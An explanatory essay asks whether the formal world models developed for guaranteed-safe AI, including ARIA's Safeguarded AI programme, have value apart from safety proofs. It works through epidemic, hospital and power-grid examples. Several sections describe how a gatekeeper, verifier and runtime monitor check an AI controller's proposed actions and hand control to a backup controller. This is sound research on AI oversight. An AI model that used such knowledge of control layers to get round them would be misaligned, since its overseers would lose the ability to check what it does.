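# Would the world models built for guaranteed-safe AI be useful without the safety proofs?

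## What the world models are for, and what separate value would mean

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for keeping AI systems safe by mathematical argument as well as by testing. Under these proposals, an AI system may act only when a separate program can show that the risk of harm is below a stated limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described the three parts its members share: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper draws its inspiration from older branches of engineering. By its figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. AI developers still rely mostly on testing, which can reveal a fault but cannot show that no others remain.

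A world model is a mathematical description of the environment an AI system acts in, and its designers want human experts to be able to read and correct it. Writing one for a power network or an epidemic takes a great deal of skilled work. The original reason for doing that work is that the safety proofs depend on a world model, but nobody yet knows how much the proofs will be able to cover. The question is therefore whether scientists, engineers and planners would want the models without the proofs.

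### The three parts, on an electricity grid

Suppose an AI controller helps to run a national grid. Every five minutes it proposes a set of actions, such as raising the output of one gas plant, discharging a battery and taking a line out of service. A checking layer, which *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls a "gatekeeper", sits between the controller and the equipment.

The gatekeeper's world model describes the possible states of the grid (the output of each generator, the charge in each battery, the flow along each line) and the rules for how one state leads to another. It covers what happens to the flows when a plant fails and how demand changes with the weather. For uncertain quantities, the model uses a probability or a range instead of a single number.

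The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it might require the chance of any line overloading in the next hour to stay below one in a million. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 paper, used the same figure for power infrastructure in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors would ideally leave the choice of number to collective deliberation.

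The verifier takes the proposed actions, the world model and the specification, and tries to show that the actions meet the specification. At best, it produces a proof or a firm upper bound on the probability of failure. A weaker result is an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs for longer. A proof comes with a certificate that a small program can check. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI system that nobody trusts, but people need to trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues estimate at a few hundred lines of human-written code. If the actions pass, the grid carries them out. If they fail, a simpler backup controller takes over.

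The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million over four years to the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). David Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann has since replaced him as its director (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, programme web page). ARIA has shifted the programme's focus from controlling physical systems to building a general toolkit for mathematical assurance (Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA, 2025). The programme is due to end in late 2027 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, programme thesis, revised May 2026).

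### Why a claim about outcomes needs a model

The controller can be treated as a function *f* that turns meter readings *x* into commands *f*(*x*). Some useful claims concern *f* alone. One is that, for every permitted *x*, the controller never orders a plant to exceed its rated output. Another is that a tiny change in a reading never produces a large change in the command, a property called adversarial robustness. An analyst can settle both claims by studying the controller, because they involve only its inputs and outputs.

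"No line will overload" is a different sort of claim. Its truth depends on how current divides among the lines, on what customers do next and on whether a storm arrives, and none of that is in *f*. The analyst has to add a model *M* that gives, for each state of the grid and each command, the states that may follow. The claim then becomes:

*For every starting state in a set S, and for every behaviour that M allows, the probability of an overload within n steps is at most p.*

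Without *M*, the sentence cannot be written, because nothing defines an overload or connects one to a command. Dalrymple and colleagues call this the difference between input-output relations and input-outcome relations.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. The rule about rated output relies on an unstated model of the world, even though it looks like a pure input-output claim, because an engineer chose the rating with some picture in mind of what heat does to a turbine. Much of the appeal of a formal world model is that it makes such assumptions explicit, so other engineers can dispute them. The model doesn't have to describe everything. To prevent overloads, for example, it needs the total demand in each district but can leave out individual kettles.

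### What a proof leaves open

A proof of this kind applies to the model. Validation checks whether the model matches the grid by comparing its predictions with observations. People easily confuse proof with validation because "proven safe" sounds like a statement about the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length an essay by Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, who illustrates the gap with the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

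That post concedes the point but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees, and the real temperature always stays below 50, any proof that relies only on that limit also holds for the real system. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. This is a good answer, but someone still needs measurements to support the claim that the real temperature always stays below 50. Deriving the model from the laws of physics does not remove that need. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

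They also give a simple formula for how model error weakens the safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If ε is one in a thousand, even a perfect proof guarantees only about a 75% chance of a safe day. To guarantee 99.9%, ε has to fall to roughly 3.5 in a million. The value of ε has to come from validation, since the theorem does not provide it.

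This matters for the models' separate value because a grid planner with no interest in proofs would also want validation. Soundness is less obviously useful to the planner. A verifier may need only an upper limit on a cable's temperature, such as 50 degrees, while a planner deciding whether to replace the cable wants to know what temperature to expect.

### Other things called world models

In robotics and video generation, "world model" usually means a neural network trained to predict what a camera or sensor will register next. The name is the same and the object is quite different. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on a scale from 0 to 5, by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

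- At level 0 there is no world model, only assumptions buried in the training data.
- At level 1 the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read. The networks of robotics and video generation generally belong here.
- At level 2 a machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect, and people test it by checking that it gives enough weight to particular models that humans have written.
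- At level 3 human experts have fully audited the causal models.
- At level 4 there is a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law.
- At level 5 the world model disappears again, because the specification holds in every possible world.

ARIA's original programme aimed at levels 2 to 4. Using machine learning does not by itself lower a model's level on the scale. An AI system can draft a level 3 model, provided that experts then audit all of it. The scale also does not measure how well a model predicts. A level 1 network might forecast tomorrow's grid flows better than any model an engineer could read, which makes it a serious alternative wherever a good forecast is enough.

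In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model sits outside the AI system, as Ammann explained on The Cognitive Revolution, and people use it to check what the system proposes. This is different from the "world models" that researchers debate whether language models have inside them.

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot is a case from the middle ground. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, its developers trained it entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but adding three springs to the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody has a certified bound on the error of those springs. This explicit physical model was useful without a proof, though the developers did not need guaranteed-safe AI as a reason to build it.

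### Two ways for the proofs to fall short

"The proofs never scale" could mean two things, and the models would come out of them in very different condition.

In a narrow-only outcome, verifiers work for a grid controller or a warehouse system but never for a general-purpose AI. Defenders of the approach already concede much of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes it as suited to domains with solid science and little chaos, such as grids and supply chains, and as a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. One commenter under the post asks how anybody would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work remains if people use such AI only where formal checks are possible. The value of the narrow-only outcome depends on that fraction.

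Nearly every practical use of the models remains if they are limited to narrow applications. The gatekeeper can still protect the grid, a planning tool can still attach a checkable guarantee to its recommendations, and a regulator can still check a supplier's certificate without trusting the supplier. But this limit gives up the hope of containing very capable general systems directly, which was the purpose of the work for many of the researchers behind it. The post replies that a workflow able to produce many narrow applications would add up to something fairly general.

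The best-known achievements of formal verification are in software, so they should be credited to world models with some caution. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attack by hired testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The "world" in a proof like that is mostly a description of the hardware and of what an attacker may do. HACMS is good evidence that proofs about software can work, but it is little help in judging whether a formal model of a river basin or a cell would be worth building.

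In the no-proofs outcome, verifiers can't prove a useful safety guarantee even for the grid controller. The search for a proof might need more computing power than is available. Or a sound model might have to allow so many possible outcomes that the verifier can't prove the chance of an overload is below 100%. Another commenter on the same post expects something like this, and calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations tight enough to be useful.

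The same commenter thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, and it would still be possible without the safety proofs. Operators can compare incoming readings with the model's predictions and switch to a cautious backup when the two diverge. The models would also still be useful for simulation, for ordinary planning, such as deciding where to build the next line, and for scientific modelling. In scientific modelling, Ammann writes, "the goal is not certified autonomy" but models that are more formal, easier to combine and easier to audit. Her examples include climate and epidemiology. She suggests that verification in such fields may mean checking consistency rather than correctness. A computer might confirm, for example, that two connected sub-models use the same units and that connecting them doesn't create energy. These small proofs about the model itself could remain feasible after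 proofs about an AI controller had failed. Losing the safety proofs would rule out unattended controllers, guaranteed recommendations and certificates that a distrustful party can check.

There are options between full safety proofs and none. One design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* pairs an advanced controller with a conservative one. The verifier has to show only that the grid will stay in a condition from which the conservative controller could recover for the next couple of steps, or about ten minutes on a five-minute cycle. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. This is much less to prove, so ending up with no proofs at all looks less likely than the blunter supporters of that view suggest, though even this proof needs a sound model of the grid for those ten minutes.

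### Stand-alone value and three tests of it

The stand-alone value of a world model is the benefit it brings even if nobody uses it to prove anything about a capable AI system, minus any benefit that would have existed anyway. This includes certified controllers for narrow tasks, because their proofs aren't about capable AI systems. In the no-proofs outcome, those controllers are missing too, so any value has to come from other uses.

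Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of rigorous safety work to spread over time, because the same specifications and verification methods could be reused for each new AI system at a small extra cost. If no AI systems are verified, that saving disappears, and planners, operators and scientists would have to pay for the world models by themselves. Three questions help to judge whether they would.

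One test of a world model's separate value is whether it improves a decision or a discovery. A description of a power grid is useful to the operator only if it leads to cheaper balancing, fewer blackouts or a better-placed line. Dalrymple included a version of this test in his criteria for application areas, which should already have some working predictor or controller to allow a numerical comparison. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion, so a saving of 1% would be £70 million a year, more than the entire programme's budget. This calculation shows only that the potential saving is large.

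Building a formal world model may bring improvements that don't depend on the model being formal. A team that spends two years rebuilding a model of a power grid will clean its data, question the engineers who run the substations and probably find a mislabelled transformer, which it might also have found with a spreadsheet. The ideal test would compare two models built with the same data and staff, differing only in whether the model has an exact meaning, joins cleanly to other models and represents its uncertainty explicitly. Without that comparison, the most persuasive evidence is an error that only machine reasoning over an exact model was likely to catch, such as a dangerous combination of events among too many combinations to simulate.

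ARIA says its programmes should aim at something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". That standard is often awkward for world models, because people already build them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers write them for aircraft controllers, and scientists for epidemics and particle physics. The programme gets credit for the difference it makes, perhaps by bringing a model forward several years or by joining two models when no single institution owns both. Dalrymple's example of such a join is a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand on the power grid.

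A model has stand-alone value only if it passes all three tests. The power-flow software that a grid operator already runs improves decisions every day, but it has no stand-alone value in this sense because the operator bought it long ago for other reasons. An epidemic model that no health ministry consults fails the first test, however well composed it is.

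## How the models represent systems and uncertainty

Ordinary simulation software already stores a system's state and a rule for updating it. A formal world model differs mainly in how it combines with other models and represents uncertainty, and both features take extra work. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a COVID-19 model that shows how models are combined.

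### Stocks, flows and rates

Dalrymple calls a model's possible states its state space, and the rules for moving between them its dynamics. In many epidemic models, a state records how many people are susceptible, infectious, and so on, without tracking individuals. The dynamics describe how people move from one count to another.

Baez and colleagues write both down as a stock and flow diagram, a notation from System Dynamics, the modelling tradition that Forrester started in the 1950s. Each head count is a stock. Each movement of people is a flow, with one stock upstream and one downstream. Links record which stocks affect the rate of which flow. New infections depend on how many people are susceptible and how many are infectious, so two links point to the infection flow. A function attached to each flow turns the linked head counts into people per day, and every stock obeys one rule:

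*rate of change of a stock = total of the flows into it − total of the flows out of it*

The same function sets the rate at which people leave one stock and enter another, so the total population stays constant. Modellers who need to include births, deaths or travellers use a fuller kind of diagram, in which a flow can start or end outside the model.

### Joining an epidemic to a hospital

The COVID-19 model has one part for infection and hospital care, another for vaccination and a third for infections without symptoms. A smaller version is enough to show the method. It keeps the rates that Baez and colleagues used, leaves out vaccination and infections without symptoms, and makes hospital care a separate part, as if another team had written it.

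The epidemic part has four stocks: susceptible (*S*), exposed but not yet infectious (*E*), infectious (*I*) and recovered (*R*). The hospital part has stocks for intensive care (*C*) and ordinary wards (*W*). It also needs *I* and *R*, because patients come from *I* and go to *R*.

| Part | Flow | From → to | People per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Infection | *S* → *E* | β*SI*/*N* |
| Epidemic | Onset | *E* → *I* | *aE* |
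| Epidemic | Recovery at home | *I* → *R* | (1 − *h*)*I*/*m* |
| Epidemic | Loss of immunity | *R* → *S* | *R*/*w* |
| Hospital | Admission to intensive care | *I* → *C* | *hcI*/*m* |
| Hospital | Admission to a ward | *I* → *W* | *h*(1 − *c*)*I*/*m* |
| Hospital | Transfer to a ward | *C* → *W* | *C*/*u* |
| Hospital | Discharge | *W* → *R* | *W*/*v* |

*N* is the population, β measures how readily the infection spreads, and *a* is the rate at which exposed people become infectious. People spend an average of *m* days in *I*, and immunity lasts *w* days. A fraction *h* of infectious people need a hospital bed, and a fraction *c* of those go to intensive care for an average of *u* days. A ward stay lasts *v* days.

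Each part declares *I* and *R* as its interface, meaning the stocks that another model may share. The modeller joins the parts by stating that the two *I*s are one stock and the two *R*s are one stock. All eight flows survive. Applying the rule to each of the six stocks gives the equations of the combined model:

- d*S*/d*t* = *R*/*w* − β*SI*/*N*
- d*E*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − *aE*
- d*I*/d*t* = *aE* − *I*/*m*
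- d*C*/d*t* = *hcI*/*m* − *C*/*u*
- d*W*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *c*)*I*/*m* + *C*/*u* − *W*/*v*
- d*R*/d*t* = (1 − *h*)*I*/*m* + *W*/*v* − *R*/*w*

In the third equation, the epidemic part removes (1 − *h*)*I*/*m* people a day from *I* and the hospital part removes *hI*/*m*, for a total of *I*/*m*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people are infectious at any time and each stays infectious for 10 days. If 5% of them need hospital care, and a fifth of those need intensive care for 12 days, 20 patients enter intensive care each day and *C* settles at 240. A region with 250 intensive-care beds would seem to have enough.

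The modeller can represent a shortage of beds by making the admission rate drop as *C* nears 250. Patients whom the hospital turns away then stay in *I* and go on infecting people in the equation for *E*. A doctor would have to judge whether people that ill would still spread the disease, but the join at least puts that assumption where a doctor can find it.

### What the join guarantees

A modeller can join the diagrams and then translate the result into equations, or translate each diagram first and then add up the rates for the shared stocks. Baez and colleagues proved that both methods give the same equations. The hospital team can therefore rewrite its part knowing exactly how the new equations will fit into the joined model. The theorem doesn't cover how the joined model behaves. An epidemic that peaks in March when its part is run alone may peak in April in the joined model.

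Some mistakes still get through. For example, two teams may both have a stock called "infectious" when one of them counts only people with symptoms. Flows can also be counted twice. In a textbook epidemic model, everyone recovers at the rate *I*/*m*. If a modeller joined that model to the hospital part, *I* would drain at (1 + *h*)*I*/*m*, because the join merges stocks but keeps every flow. To prevent this, the epidemic team has to multiply its recovery rate by (1 − *h*) beforehand, so it has to know that a hospital part will be added.

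This matters because Li, Patterson and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional System Dynamics*, hope that modellers will build large models by gluing together parts that others have vetted. They suggest requiring merged stocks to have the same units, which would stop someone from gluing a head count to a percentage but would not catch the doubled flow.

The bookkeeping does catch other errors. For example, the equation that Baez and colleagues print for intensive care leaves out the factor *I* in the inflow. With the numbers above, the printed equation gives 0.001 admissions a day instead of 20. The nine printed equations should add up to zero because the population is constant, but they do so only when the *I* is restored. The error is probably typographical, because the software uses one function for both ends of a flow. However, the 2022 software could not restrict a flow's function to the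 stocks linked to that flow, so the code could contain a dependency that was missing from the diagram.

### One diagram, several readings

Most System Dynamics software treats a stock and flow diagram only as a set of differential equations. Baez and colleagues separate the diagram from its interpretation. Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) describes software that turns the same diagram into a causal loop diagram, which keeps only the influences between quantities. Li and colleagues describe a random interpretation, in which people move one at a time, at an average rate set by the flow's function.

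The planner gets a different answer about the beds by reading the same model as a random process. Under the differential equations, intensive care settles at 240 patients, so 250 beds are enough. If patients arrive at random, still averaging 20 a day, and their stays vary at random around 12 days, the number in intensive care fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 15 and exceeds 250 about a quarter of the time.

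### Data and revision

The StockFlow software by Baez and colleagues keeps the diagram separate from the parameter values and starting counts. Their example uses values for Canada, and they point out that anyone could replace these to run the model for the United States. Someone still has to estimate parameters such as β. Dalrymple planned for AI systems to do much of this work by extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, proposing corrections where the data conflict, and helping to update probability distributions as measurements arrive.

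Revising a model often means adding detail. Splitting the six stocks by three age groups gives 18 stocks, and splitting those by ten provinces gives 180, with a similar increase in flows. Li and colleagues handle this by stratification, in which the modeller writes the age structure as a separate small diagram and the software combines it with the disease diagram. The method also works when the two divisions are not independent, for example when some provinces have older populations.

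Simplifying a model is the reverse operation. In an example from Baez and colleagues, a map from a detailed diagram to a simpler one merges "recovered" and "deceased" into a single stock called "removed". The map is valid only if the removal rate equals the recovery rate plus the death rate, so another modeler can check whether the simple model agrees with the detailed one.

Ammann wants a version history designed for such models. When two people's edits conflict, the software would identify the constraint that the combined edits violate. The tools programmers use for text generally report only that both people changed the same lines.

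### Where the levels of rigour come from

The scale from 0 to 5 that Dalrymple and colleagues use for world models depends largely on how somebody made the model and who checked it afterwards. They discuss four routes:

| How the model comes about | Level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write it by hand | 4 or 5 | May be impossible for human users, economies or ecosystems |
| A language model writes it as a probabilistic program | 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit | Predicting accurately |
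| A learning system infers a distribution over theories from data | 2, or 4 after further checks | Exact calculation is usually intractable |
| Researchers derive it from the laws of physics | 4 | Enormous computing cost |

The rating in the first row seems too high. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and nobody has derived β from physics. A hand-written epidemic model that experts have fully audited belongs at level 3 by the levels' own definitions. The higher rating better suits a model of an aircraft.

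Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by comparing two procedures. An analyst can run the detailed model for a step and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then run the simple model for a step. The abstraction is sound if the second procedure allows every result that the first can produce.

A simple model of intensive care might record only whether the unit has room or is full. In a more detailed model that counts patients, 200 today might become 215 tomorrow, which leaves room, while 245 might become 255, which is too many. Both 200 and 245 count as "room" in the simple model, so to be sound it must let "room" lead to either state. It can't assign probabilities to the two outcomes, because those would depend on the exact number of patients, which it doesn't record.

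Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues would use it for human behaviour too, because they doubt that anyone can write a model of people that is both readable and very accurate. The model would list the things each person might do, and the verifier would have to check all of them. One system can mix levels of rigour, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

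### One language for many kinds of model

Stocks and flows suit populations, but other systems need other notations. A differential equation describes how a cable heats up. A Markov process, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one, suits a pump that breaks down and is repaired. A Petri net moves tokens between places, and the tokens can represent parts in a factory or molecules in a reaction. A hybrid automaton switches between sets of equations, so it can describe how a power network behaves before and after a breaker opens.

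A model that connects an epidemic, a hospital and a power grid may need several of these at once, so ARIA's programme aims for a common underlying language in which modellers can express and combine them all. Dalrymple's 2024 list of candidates has nearly twenty entries. He calls the goal a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can define kinds of things without a fixed list of what exists. He also defines dynamics broadly, as any rule for deducing something about one part of a system's history from information about another. This includes working back from hospital admissions to last week's infections.

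Category theory, the branch of mathematics behind the plan, studies how things compose. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing one arrow with the next. In the work of Baez and colleagues, the objects are interfaces and the arrows are models with those interfaces. The rule has to be associative, so joining the epidemic model to the hospital model and then adding the grid model gives the same result as joining the hospital and grid models first. Teams can therefore work in any order.

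A translation that respects composition is called a functor. The theorem about the two routes to the same equations in effect proves that the translation from diagrams to differential equations is a functor. If every modelling language has this structure, one piece of software can handle the joining for all of them. Ammann bets that they do, reasoning that Petri nets, hybrid automata and electronic circuits are all collections of objects related under specific rules.

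The mathematics can't supply the contents of a model, and some translations between modeling languages work in only one direction. Baez and colleagues note that their fuller stock and flow diagrams can describe more systems than Petri nets with standard reaction rates, which always produce polynomial equations. A general language must be at least as expressive as the most expressive language it includes. More expressive languages are usually harder to analyze automatically, so tools will probably still need restricted languages inside the general one.

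ARIA has funded 22 theory projects to work on the foundations. The intended output is a dissertation-length definition of the languages. Ammann compares the ambition to Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis for the SQL database language. Engineers can already exchange models through established simulation standards, so a new language will have to offer them something more.

### CatColab and its users

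The most accessible software of this kind is CatColab, a browser-based tool from the Topos Institute, which does research in applied category theory. A user picks what the tool calls a logic, such as stock and flow diagrams, database schemas or biochemical networks, then builds a model in it and runs analyses on that model. Topos Institute's *CatColab* page shows an epidemic simulation and a search for feedback loops in a model of a cap-and-trade system. ModelCollab, an earlier browser tool, similarly lets users edit System Dynamics diagrams together.

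CatColab is young. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced a "pre-alpha" release in October 2024, and Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) placed the tool at an early alpha stage the following May. In January 2026, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) described the release that first let users join models. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) reports that users could not join stock and flow diagrams by their shared stocks, as in the hospital example, until the June release. That release also added an edit history and support for differential equations with polynomial rates. The epidemic and hospital equations have polynomial rates as long as *N* is constant.

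Much of CatColab's more advanced functionality is not yet available. The June release connects it to AlgebraicJulia, the family of scientific packages that includes StockFlow, but only as a proof of concept. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, July 2026) discusses how to connect Decapodes, a package for physical simulation. None of the new features Topos Institute announced in June concerns uncertainty.

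There is little evidence of practical use so far. The Topos Institute offers consulting to scientists and government agencies, though its CatColab page names no clients. According to its *Collaborative modelling* page, the institute is adapting AlgebraicJulia for project management in systems engineering, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The *CatColab* README tells users not to store anything critical or sensitive in the tool.

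The best-documented users are Canadian agencies, but they used a fuller COVID-19 model that Baez and colleagues simplified to make their StockFlow example. Saskatchewan relied on the fuller model for daily reporting and planning. The Public Health Agency of Canada used it for weekly reports on all ten provinces, and First Nations and Inuit Health used it for reports to provincial groupings of First Nations reserves. Their experience supports epidemic modelling in general, but can't be credited to the category theory, because none of them used the StockFlow version. Writing three years after Baez and colleagues, Li and colleagues still present their main use cases as ones they "foresee".

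### Lower and upper probability

The COVID-19 example uses a single number for each parameter. When there is plenty of data, a modeller can replace that number with a probability distribution, which represents Bayesian uncertainty. Sometimes nobody has grounds for choosing one distribution over another, which is called Knightian uncertainty. Early in an epidemic, for example, doctors may believe that between 3% and 5% of infectious people will need hospital care but have no idea where in that range the true figure lies.

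Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives different probabilities depending on the scale the modeller uses. Suppose the average hospital stay is between 5 and 20 days. If every length of stay is equally likely, the chance that the average is under 10 days is one third. The modeller could just as well use the daily discharge rate, which lies between 0.05 and 0.2. If every rate is equally likely, the same chance is two thirds. Dalrymple makes the more general point that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure.

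The alternative is to keep the whole set of distributions that the evidence can't rule out. For any event *A*, such as a shortage of beds:

- The **lower probability** of *A* is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives to *A*.
- The **upper probability** of *A* is the largest.

Strictly, the lower and upper probabilities are the infimum and supremum over the set, since the probabilities in it may approach a limit without reaching it. The lower probability of *A* equals one minus the upper probability that *A* does not happen. If the set contains a single distribution, both numbers equal the ordinary probability of *A*. They are 0 and 1 if the set contains every distribution, in which case the model gives no useful information about *A*.

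In the random version of the hospital model, a hospital fraction of 5% gives about a one-in-four chance of needing more than 250 intensive-care beds. At 3%, intensive care averages 144 patients and the chance is almost zero. The lower probability is therefore close to 0 and the upper probability about 0.25. Nobody has measured the hospital fraction well, and a single probability would not show how much the result depends on it.

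Dalrymple wants one formalism for both kinds of uncertainty. His candidate is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any blend of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the model returns no answer.

When a model combines the two kinds of uncertainty, the order in which it settles them can affect the result. For example, a model might include a fair coin and a second object that shows heads or tails for unknown reasons. If the second object settles before the toss, the two match with probability one half. If it settles afterwards and may respond to the coin, the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. Dalrymple calls this dependence on order "very inconvenient" for probabilistic programming and asked ARIA's researchers to look for a version without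 it. The bounds also tend to widen as a model runs further into the future, which limits how far ahead a planner can use them.

### The price of caution on a power grid

An invented example from electricity planning shows how someone with no interest in AI proofs could use the bounds. A grid planner must decide how much reserve to hold for the next hour. The forecast error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 200 MW. The grid may also lose between 0 and 400 MW of supply, and the planner has no basis for assigning probabilities within that range. A shortfall occurs when the error plus the loss exceeds the reserve. The planner will accept a shortfall probability of 0.001.

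The upper probability comes from the case where the loss is always 400 MW. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.001, so the reserve must be 400 + 3.09 × 200, or about 1,018 MW. If the planner assumes that every loss between 0 and 400 MW is equally likely and unrelated to the forecast error, averaging the shortfall probability over that range gives a reserve of about 900 MW. The table adds two simpler assumptions and shows what would happen under each if the loss turned out to be 400 MW.

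| Assumption about the further loss | Reserve for a 0.001 risk | Actual risk if the loss is 400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 618 MW | 0.138 |
| Always 200 MW | 818 MW | 0.018 |
| Uniform from 0 to 400 MW | 900 MW | 0.006 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 400 MW | 1,018 MW | 0.001 |

The cautious choice requires an extra 118 MW of reserve. If reserve cost £10 per megawatt for each hour, also an invented figure, the extra would cost £1,180 an hour, or about £10 million a year. In return, the planner avoids a risk that could be six times the target.

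Much of the apparent reduction in the uniform case comes from assuming that the loss and the forecast error are unrelated. If storms caused both, and the largest losses always came with the largest errors, the uniform case would also require about 1,018 MW. The worst-case figure already covers that possibility.

However, this is the worst case only within the set the planner chose. If the standard deviation could be as high as 250 MW, the reserve would have to rise to about 1,173 MW. The calculation also assumes that the normal curve holds far out in its tail, where data are scarce.

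A spreadsheet is enough for an example this small. Formal modelling would be more useful if the 400 MW limit came from several joined models and somebody had to trace which assumption produced it. Even with the small version, the planner can work out how much better information would reduce the reserve. Each megawatt taken off the top of the range reduces the reserve by a megawatt, while raising the bottom has no effect. If a study of past failures showed that the loss never exceeds 250 MW, the cautious reserve would fall to 868 MW, less than the uniform assumption required before the study.

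## The theoretical case for and against separate value

The grid planner who used a worst-case range to set a reserve got some benefit from a formal model without any proof about an AI system. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI make broader claims of this kind, and Dalrymple put one into the original 2024 thesis for ARIA's programme. He wanted the programme to demonstrate three things:

- a shared language and platform in which people can maintain models of real systems and check proof certificates
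- advanced AI systems that help experts build "best-in-class" models of complex systems, and help train controllers that people can verify against those models
- an AI controller, working behind a gatekeeper, that earns significant economic value in a critical setting

He wrote that success with any one of these would make the programme valuable. The gatekeeper needs safety proofs, but the modelling platform and the expert-built models could mostly succeed without them, so his claim implies that the models are worth having on their own. He gave no argument for this at that point in the thesis, but Ammann has since given two, one about reuse and one about partial results.

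### Reuse and partial results

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann repeats the argument that developers can spread the cost of building a world model over many AI systems. Without proofs, developers would lose that saving, but planners, operators and scientists could still spread the cost by using the same model for different questions. Ammann's 2026 thesis relies on similar reuse, since she expects the most important applications to come from people who build on the programme's open-source tools after it ends.

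In an invented example, a grid model costs £10 million to build and £1 million to adapt to each new question, and each answer is worth £3 million. Answering one question loses £8 million, answering five breaks even, and answering ten makes a profit of £10 million. If adapting the model costs £3 million each time, the £10 million is never recovered, however many questions the model answers. The cost of adapting the model therefore matters at least as much as the cost of building it.

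Adapting a world model to a new use may take a lot of work, because Dalrymple and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and the context of use. For example, a planner replacing cables needs to know how they age, which a model of the next hour's flows can ignore. Composition should help, since another team could write the part about ageing and join it to the existing model. But the epidemic team in the hospital example had to change its recovery rate before its model could be joined, so some of the work falls on people who have already finished their part. Reuse looks most realistic for questions close to the original one.

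Ammann also argues that the approach would have "significant societal value" even if it never becomes a full solution. Her examples in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* include verified computer hardware, software rewritten to be free of bugs, better-protected water and transport systems, and a pandemic defence that combines DNA screening with automated antibody production. Nearly all of them need proofs that work in a narrow domain, so they are a good reason to value the narrow-only outcome but give little reason to think the world models would be useful with no proofs at all.

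An argument in the 2026 thesis fits that case better. AI systems will probably write more and more scientific models, and Ammann wants people to benefit from this "without ceding control to unexplainable 'black boxes'". A readable model lets an expert disagree with a particular assumption, even if no one has proved a theorem about the model. How much this helps depends on whether experts read the models and find mistakes.

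### Containing outcomes and comparing hypotheses

Safety engineers and scientists want different things from a model. A safety proof can use a sound over-approximation, which errs towards allowing too much. Scientists want a model that rules things out, because an observation can count against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made it unlikely or impossible. A model that allows almost anything is easy to keep sound, but testing it teaches us little.

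Suppose an epidemic starts with 100 cases and grows at between 10% and 20% a day, continuously compounded. After *t* days there are 100*e*^(*rt*) cases, where *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2. The range widens quickly:

| Day | Fewest cases | Most cases | Most divided by fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 272 | 739 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 739 | 5,460 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 2,009 | 40,343 | 20 |
| 60 | 40,343 | 16.3 million | 403 |

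After 30 days, the sound range runs from about 2,000 to 40,000 cases, even if the growth rate changes from day to day, as long as it stays between 10% and 20%. Within those limits, a health service that can cope with 50,000 cases is guaranteed to have enough capacity. But the range doesn't help an epidemiologist work out whether the rate is 12% or 18%, because those rates lead to about 3,700 and 22,000 cases, which both fall within it.

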